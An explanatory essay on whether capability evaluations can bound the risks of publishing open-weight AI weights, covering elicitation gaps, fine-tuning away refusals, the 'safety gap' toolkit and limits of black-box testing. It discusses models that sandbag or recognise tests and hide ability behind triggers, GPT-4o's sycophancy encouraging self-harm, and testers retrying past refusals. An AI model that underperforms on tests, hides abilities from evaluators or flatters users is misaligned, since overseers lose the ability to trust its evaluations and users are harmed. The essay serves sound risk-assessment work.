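# Can capability evaluations bound the risks of releasing open-weight models, and does black-box testing understate them?

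## Open weights, capability tests and the four premises of a risk ceiling

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models. A developer cannot take weights back once it has published them. Before publishing, it can run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in fields where ability is dangerous, above all biology and computer hacking.

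Low scores on these tests are one reason to think a release is safe enough. People disagree about how strong a reason they are, partly because a tester with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read replies, may see less of a model's ability than people who later download the model and train it further.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to generate the next stretch of text from the one before. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Training, a very expensive process, sets the weights. They hold what the model learned, so anyone with a copy of them has, for practical purposes, the model.

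"Open-weight" implies less disclosure than "open-source". A developer that publishes weights often withholds the training data and the full code, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run it on their own or rented hardware, train it further, and share copies of the original or the modified version.

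The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that no supplier will alter or retire. Researchers also benefit. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to DeepSeek-R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. The economic value is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it for advanced open-weight models, and argued instead from figures for open science and open-source software.

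With a closed model, every request passes through systems that the developer controls. The developer can use filters to block dangerous prompts and replies. It can also watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close their accounts. If it discovers a flaw after launch, it can patch the model or withdraw it.

Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these controls. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the person running the model can leave it switched off. Nobody monitors a model on a private machine, and there is no account to ban. A corrected version does not replace existing copies. If a hosting site deletes the files, the model becomes harder to find, but existing copies keep working and spreading. The licence still applies, but it may not prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models,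 a use that Meta's licence expressly forbade.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate that developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model's weights were open and people were downloading them more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

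The protections that come with a downloaded model are those the developer trained into its weights. The developer usually does this through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds and can leave much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, chosen to teach it a task, style or habit. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a legal assistant, but it can also remove the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers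 can only aim to make removing safeguards laborious.

### What a capability evaluation measures

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and measure how well it does. Biology evaluations often use questions because having a model work with a real pathogen would be too dangerous. A tester might describe a virus culture that keeps failing, ask the model what has gone wrong, and mark the reply against an answer key that working virologists wrote. Testers reason that a model that can fix a harmless experiment might also be able to help with a harmful one.

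Hacking can be tested more directly, since an attack on a simulated target hurts nobody. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a vulnerability (a flaw in a piece of software) and asks for a complete exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw). The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker hijack the target. NIST published Kimi K3's results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In that assessment, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 samples, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

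AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from the first foothold to the final objective without human help. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The ranges are in some respects easier to attack than a well-defended company, because no defenders respond and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

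These tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when pushed. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a fault of propensity, and a model may be able to write an exploit yet decline every request for one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks ("dual-use" knowledge has both harmless and harmful uses). The developer of a closed model can maintain its refusals, but an open-weight model's refusals last only until someone trains them away, so an evaluator who wants to know the risk of a release has to ask what the model could do without them.

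Models do not always show their full ability at the first request. Elicitation means drawing out that ability through careful prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can be very simple. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), the testers got past the refusals with a few more tries.

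Even after thorough testing, someone else may get more out of the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test found and the most a given actor could extract. AISI allowed each model five attempts at every short hacking task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. It still thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not look for elicitation methods or optimisations that might have suited them better.

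### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the general ability of both kinds of model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

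On the research group Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap looks wider in hacking. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the top open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as lacking meaningful safeguards against misuse.

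AISI's estimates are a little lower. In July 2026 it put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests and because a stalled attack may reflect poor long-range planning as easily as poor hacking.

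AISI's 8 December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

The published lags range from about two months to seven or more, and they can all be right because they measure different things. The subject matters most, and open models are further behind in hacking than on general indexes. There are at least two possible reasons for this. One involves distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a training set made of Claude's replies would contain few examples of it. The news site The Decoder suggests that this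 may be why Kimi K3 trails so far on exploits. The other reason is deliberate restraint. According to Maier, Moonshot measured and then reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The model still matched its June rival on AISI's ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also records a longer lag outside hacking, of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

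The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared on 4 November. As Raschka notes, it had grown to 93 by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. A figure taken on release day will therefore usually be lower than one taken between releases. Averages over several months, such as Epoch AI's four, smooth out this variation.

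The measured lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the choice of test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests), found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. A likely explanation is that developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, either deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into the training data. If so, estimates from public benchmarks somewhat understate the lag.

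Most of these comparisons cover only publicly available closed models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, in which case the lag behind the best existing model would be longer. The public comparison is still useful for security planning. AISI treats the lag as a few months of preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards.

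### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose that a developer tests a model, gets low scores in biology and hacking, and concludes that publishing the weights will do little harm. The scores describe what one group of testers managed in a limited time. The conclusion covers everything that anybody may do with the weights for as long as copies exist. To get from one to the other, the developer can draw on four premises:

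1. Elicitation: the testers' best result is at least as high as anything that a relevant actor could extract from the model.
2. Validity: low scores on the test tasks mean little ability to cause harm.
3. Availability: whatever harm remains possible adds little to what existing models and tools already allow.
4. Persistence: all this stays true after the release.

The elicitation premise turns a test result into an upper bound on the model's capability. It holds that *a* ≤ *t*, where *t* is the testers' best score and *a* is the best score that any relevant actor could get from the same weights. The elicitation gap, *a* − *t*, is then zero or less. Which actors are relevant depends on the threat model, which states who would misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what skill, data and money. An amateur with one graphics card and a government laboratory with a computing budget will have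 different values of *a*, so a test may set a ceiling for the amateur but not for the laboratory.

Let *h* be the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer has observed that *t* is below *h*. If the elicitation premise also holds, then *a* is below *h*, and no relevant actor can raise the model's score on that test to *h*.

But *h* is a point on a test, and the harm would happen in a real laboratory or on a real network. The validity premise connects the two by requiring that a model which does badly on virology questions would be of little practical use to someone trying to grow a virus. The premise also has to cover the kinds of help that the test leaves out. For instance, a model that cannot finish a simulated attack alone might still save a skilled hacker a good deal of time.

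The persistence premise is needed because *a* can rise even if the weights don't change. People may find better fine-tuning methods, build better tools around the model, or gain access to cheaper computing. A company with a closed model can rely on a weaker assumption, since it can repeat the tests next year and withdraw the model if the results have become worrying. For a weight release, *a* must stay below *h* for as long as the model is in circulation and the claim is supposed to hold.

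A claim of low absolute risk needs the premises of elicitation, validity and persistence, but not availability. Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability being available, whoever supplied it. If no relevant actor can ever get dangerous help from the model, the abilities of other models make no difference to the claim. Without elicitation, somebody may get a higher score than the testers did. Without validity, a model with a low score may still be dangerous. Without persistence, the ceiling may hold on the day of release but fail a year later.

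Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A claim that this risk is low depends instead on the availability premise. A developer could concede that its model would greatly help hackers and still argue that publishing it changes little, because an equally able model is already free to download. High scores do not refute this argument. Its supporters still need tests to compare the new model with existing ones, and the comparison must still hold after people modify both.

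A model that can do little harm in total can add only a little to the harm that was already possible, but a small addition doesn't imply that the model can do little harm. If a developer releases a model as dangerous as one already public, the second release may add little, but the danger from that capability is at least as great as it was after the first.

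## What a test result proves about the most a model can do

Testers can observe *t*, their own best score, but they have to infer *a*, the best score that any relevant actor could get. For fixed weights and a fixed test, *a* depends on the budget *B* of money, computing and time. If *s*(*m*) is the model's average score under an elicitation method *m*, then *a*(*B*) is the highest *s*(*m*) among all methods that fit within *B*.

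Testers try a few of these methods. If they stay within *B*, their best average score is at most *a*(*B*), because that maximum includes their methods, so their result is a lower bound on what the model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task with that kind of help, provided the testers have ruled out luck and memorised answers, but a failure proves only that these testers did not get it to do the task with these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that the most harmful behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, and that established methods cannot estimate the worst case with high confidence.

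A model's test score can fall far below the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. The developers of Project Naptime then gave the model new scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises the model's work into steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first score was a fair measurement of one set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

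### What a hundred failures show

Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. Its success rate per attempt, *p*, may still be above zero. The probability of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)^100, and setting this to 5% gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, *p* ≈ 3%.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

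An attacker who can make many attempts may succeed even when the success rate per attempt is only 1% or 2%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once. Testers who made 100 attempts at the same task would have had about a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

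| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 5% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps an attacker only if they can recognise a success and start again after a failure. Whether they can do either depends on the field. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that hacking often meets the first condition, because an exploit either opens the target or doesn't. The second depends on the target. An attacker can work on a private copy of a program as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Biology is probably less favourable to repeated attempts, because somebody with 200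 suggestions for rescuing a virus culture would have to try them in a laboratory to find the good one.

More trials narrow the interval, up to a point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials with no harmful replies are enough to rule out a 1% rate of them with a 5% chance of error. Rare behaviour is much harder to exclude. If 100,000 trials produced no harmful replies, the odds that the true rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000 would fall by less than half.

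All of these calculations assume a fixed method and concern only sampling error, the error that comes from making a limited number of attempts. Kaur stresses that the rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the rest of the procedure as well as the model. If the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo had run their original set-up ten thousand more times, they would have had a very precise estimate of about 5%, but still no evidence of the 71%. Medical reviewers have a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask also how long the patients were studied and how thoroughly the researchers looked.

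### Better results from the same weights

Researchers regularly find ways to get more out of a model after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed these post-training enhancements and sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser
- prompting, for instance asking the model to reason step by step
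- scaffolding
- ways of choosing among many candidate solutions
- better data for fine-tuning

The review compared enhancements across tasks by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with computing power *C* does as well as a plain model trained with *C*′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*. Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. One enhancement was a verifier, a model trained to rate 100 candidate answers to a maths problem and submit the best. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, a gain of more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original computing, although each answer then took about 200 times as much computing to produce. Fine-tuning for the enhancements in the review typically took less than 1% of the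 computing used in the original training.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the papers they drew on may have favoured benchmarks on which a new method did well. A high estimate can also mean that extra training does little for a particular benchmark. They suspect diminishing returns when people combine several enhancements for one task, but they lacked the data to check. They also leave open whether the total gain has a ceiling. A developer who knew that ceiling could add it to the test score to get an upper bound.

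Experiments since then have measured some of these gains directly. Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve the hacking ability of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. They allowed no human advice or help from a stronger model. The baseline solved 58% of 36 held-out tasks from a competition for high-school students on the first attempt. The best method, counting repeated attempts, solved over 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

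Some of their methods needed only prompts, such as having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. In another, which used the model's weights, the researchers fine-tuned it on 33 runs in which it had solved practice tasks, and it then did better on tasks it had not seen. Too much of this training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times.

The broadest recent measurement is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), in which AISI researchers tested up to 12 closed models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. They added only simple aids, letting the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room and submit another answer. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of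 expert-level maths problems. Raising it from 64,000 to five million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. These are averages, and models differed widely. Scores rose by only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software-engineering benchmarks, which testers already run with large budgets.

Hacking was among the fields where extra computing helped most. All ten models that attempted AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's July comparison of open-weight and closed models allowed only 2.5 million, a limit that can understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance of completing four-hour tasks. Tasks that take humans longer also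 take models more tokens, so a fixed limit rules out the longest tasks first. No model finished the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefited less from several separate attempts, apparently because they solved more tasks in one long run. But they usually scored higher with large budgets, and solved harder tasks. A test with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate by a wider margin what this year's model can do.

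### Why testers have to outdo attackers

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything the model can do. But they allow that evaluations could, in principle, assess the risk of human misuse. A human attacker can't use an ability that no human can draw out of the model. So if testers are better than every attacker at finding dangerous uses and find none, attackers shouldn't find any either.

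This reasoning requires the testers to have a real advantage, which the developer of a closed model can give them. They can work with a version that has had no refusal training and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks, while customers only send prompts. Once the weights are public, attackers can do the same, and Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers are then on "essentially the same footing" as evaluators.

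People with the same access to a model may not have the same skill or resources. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government with money and specialists. They add that such a government may have little use for a model no better than its own experts, unless the model lets it automate attacks at scale. The developer also has some advantages it does not share, such as the original training data and often a large amount of computing power.

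A small team tests the model for a few weeks, but any number of attackers can download it and keep experimenting for years. To bound the risk, the testers have to get more out of the model than the most successful attacker will. If that attacker publishes the method, less skilled people can copy it.

### A model that recognises its tests

In the examples so far, a failed test meant that the testers had missed a better method. A model could also fail because it handles test prompts differently. For example, it could detect evaluation prompts and send them to a weak component that answers poorly, while using its full ability on all other prompts. Testers who see only prompts and replies could not distinguish this model from one that lacks the ability, however many evaluation prompts they sent.

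An imaginary lookup table that contains the right answer to every test question and nothing else would mislead testers in the opposite direction. It would get full marks but be useless to anyone with a new question. Neither machine resembles a real language model, but we can only say so because of what we believe about how models work. Testers need such beliefs to generalise from the prompts they tried to the ones they did not.

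Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes the related case of a model that behaves differently only when a hidden trigger is present. If each test prompt has probability *ε* of containing the trigger, then *m* prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*. For example, if one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 prompts will all miss it about 90% of the time. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, the expected error of any black-box estimate of the risk is at least proportional to this probability. Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies does not help unless the tester knows something about the trigger.

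This problem is partly reduced for misuse of an open-weight model, because an attacker's prompts probably look much like the testers' prompts, and a model that performs badly for the testers may well perform badly for the attacker too. But the hidden ability becomes dangerous once somebody unlocks it, and fine-tuning is an obvious way to try. Testers who want to anticipate this have to train the model as well as prompt it. Experiments on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, give some evidence of how well training uncovers hidden abilities.

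### Ceilings that hold under stated conditions

Engineers rate a bridge for certain loads, assume regular inspections, and give it a design life. They do not usually have to prove that it can never fail. A developer can similarly claim that attackers with budget *B* and a stated level of skill will not reach the danger threshold *h* with a model before date *T*. This is a conditional bound, *a*(*B*, *T*) < *h*.

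The lower-bound argument does not rule this out. It shows that *t* cannot exceed what the model can achieve on the testers' own budget, but the testers may have spent much more than *B*. If they also used methods at least as good as the attackers', their score may well be higher than anything the attackers could get. Such a score would limit only what those attackers could achieve, not everything the model could ever do, but that may be enough for a decision about release.

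According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI code of practice requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. Developers do not always show that they have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that promised intensive elicitation and admitted that others might put in much more effort, but did not justify its claim that its own tests were comprehensive enough.

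Testers can support a conditional bound by showing that further effort no longer raises the score much. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts, and the number of steps in each, until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the end of a test, and call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If growth stayed that slow, an attacker who used 1,000 times as many tokens as the testers would gain less than three percentage points.

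A score that levels off under one method can keep rising under another. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had stopped gaining much from longer runs by 16,000 tokens. But when the researchers split ten million tokens across ten separate attempts instead of using them all on one, the share of cases with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%, though a user would still have to recognise the good answer. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in hacking tasks. Simple repetition brought diminishing returns, but revising the prompt after each failure solved more tasks, though it required one extra call to the model per attempt.

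Performance can also level off because of the test set-up, such as a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, and a plateau may not last into the next generation of models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. When McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on "The Last Ones", two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. Only a low plateau like Sonnet 4.5's would give a developer any reassurance.

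For an open-weight model, testers would want to see scores level off well below *h* under several methods, including fine-tuning, and under combinations of them. They would also want to know that these methods work, because a failed attempt is informative only if the same attempt would probably have succeeded on a model that had the ability. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get as much evidence about a one-in-1,000 behaviour. But if a campaign is equally likely to fail on both kinds of model, as a black-box test would be with the imaginary test-recogniser, its failure provides no evidence. Testers can estimate these rates by trying their methods on models whose abilities they already know.

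The bound fails if somebody outside the stated group attacks, if the named attackers spend more than *B*, or if a new method arrives before *T*. It also fails if the model was holding back during testing and the testers did not notice. *Safety cases*, the structured arguments engineers use to justify dangerous systems, can account for these possibilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It requires evidence for each claim and uses "defeaters" to record the reasons why that evidence might not support the claim.

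*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports outside reviewers' objections to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and that some of its tests were narrow or overlapped. They also argued, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that black-box tests of behaviour cannot by themselves give enough assurance for a decision where an error would have very serious consequences. Publishing the weights of a possibly dangerous model is such a decision.

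All these arguments also require a low score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that developers could already make reasonable arguments from inability, but expected them to become less central in the long run. In hacking, they are getting harder to make. A developer whose model attacks simulated networks as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro does will struggle to argue that the model can't help an attacker.

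## What black-box testing misses

Testers' access to a model partly determines how close they get to *a*, the best score that a relevant actor could reach. Before release, outside testers usually have only black-box access, which is far less than people have once they can download the weights.

### From prompts to full access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside evaluators of the leading closed models had too little access for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, they had only black-box access and a few documents at the time. With black-box access, there are far too many possible prompts to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it or fine-tune it, which is one way to find "dormant" abilities that safety training has suppressed but not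 removed.

Even attacks that use only prompts often start with access to a model's internals. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models. Researchers used an open model's internals to find prompts that defeated its safeguards, then tried the same prompts on the closed models.

The 2024 paper reviews other people's experiments and covers audits of every kind, including audits for bias. Much of it concerns closed models, whose users, like black-box testers, cannot look inside them. The case for giving auditors deeper access is stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers will then have full access to the model.

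In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) develop the distinction into a taxonomy of three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels cover information and time as well as access to the model itself.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters switched off on request | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data; the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word | Reading and changing internal activations; fine-tuning towards any objective the testers define |
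| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics left out of the training data, safeguards in use | Detailed settings and the developer's test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is a form of black-box access, AL2 includes fine-tuning access, and AL3 is full access. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They found no case of outside evaluators receiving full access to a closed model.

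More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A tester who has read all the documentation may still be unable to find a hidden trigger by prompting, and a tester with full access needs extra days to use that access.

AL1 gives testers more access than many real black-box tests do, because it includes a version of the model without refusal training. But an open-weight release gives the public still more. Anyone with the weights has the model access of AL3, with no time limit. They lack only the information, such as the training data and internal reports. The developer's own staff can use everything in the table before release, if they choose to.

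### Refusals scored as failures

If a model refuses a test task, a simple scoring rule gives it a zero, the same as for a wrong answer, so the average score does not separate inability from unwillingness.

Some refusals are obvious. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on it. Partial refusals are harder to spot. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 40 problems from hacking competitions. The model sometimes described a strategy in general terms without using its tools to carry it out. Meta calls these replies "soft refusals" and thinks they may help explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hardest problems, although it solved more of the 40 than any of the other three models.

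A model could give a vague plan because it is refusing to share details or because it does not know the next step. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reading the model's written reasoning can help testers tell the two apart. Testers can check more directly by removing the model's refusals and testing it again.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what a model knows separately from what it is willing to say. They would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Their substitute is a product of two scores:

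effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also takes the option the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have written a refusal.

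Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote 1,111 such questions with the help of another model, and used an automated grader to decide whether each reply complied. The safety gap is the difference in the product between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After somebody removes its safeguards, accuracy falls to 68% and compliance rises to 98%, which gives 0.68 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.63. Effective dangerous capability is now 19 times as high, even though the model is slightly less accurate. A tester who had only the 0.035 figure might conclude that the model was almost useless to an attacker.

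Dombrowski and colleagues tested five models from Llama-3, Meta's open-weight family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. The researchers then removed the safeguards in several ways, including fine-tuning on only 51 examples. Compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. Meta's safety training had made the models less willing to answer without making them much less knowledgeable.

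The gap widened as the models got bigger because their accuracy rose, and the gap roughly equals accuracy when compliance goes from nearly zero to nearly one. At 95% compliance, the product of compliance and accuracy is 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.81 for one with 85%. With safeguards on, the product stayed below 0.05 for almost every model. Somebody who tested each new Llama model as Meta released it would have seen scores barely change while the models' knowledge grew.

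The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with dangerous requests far more often than related models did before any modification. High initial compliance makes the safety gap smaller, but only because the safeguards were weaker to begin with. For a weight release, the figure that matters is therefore the product measured without safeguards. The gap measures how much a test with safeguards would understate that figure.

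The product is a rough measure. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25. The two factors also come from different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their figure is too high if models know less about the dangerous questions than about the harmless ones. Choosing the correct answer on a multiple-choice test also doesn't show that a model can give advice a person could use.

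The tests covered only two model families, Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The gap grew with model size in both, but neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), undoing protections added after the main training often takes little effort, but the amount varies and is not always clear. A model with other safeguards may therefore have a larger or smaller gap than Llama-3. The results better support the narrower claim that a low score from a model with ordinary refusal training is weak evidence of what the same weights can do without that training.

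Fine-tuning of this kind exposes knowledge the model already has, but an attacker may also want to add new knowledge. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Safety-gap measurements don't include this kind of training.

### Filters, tools and time

When a filter around a closed model blocks a reply, the tester learns about the service but not about the model's ability. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model.

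For capability tests, evaluators can ask the developer to switch the filters off. NIST reports that AISI and CAISI did this for the American closed models they compared with Kimi K3. With the filters on, the closed models might have scored lower, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

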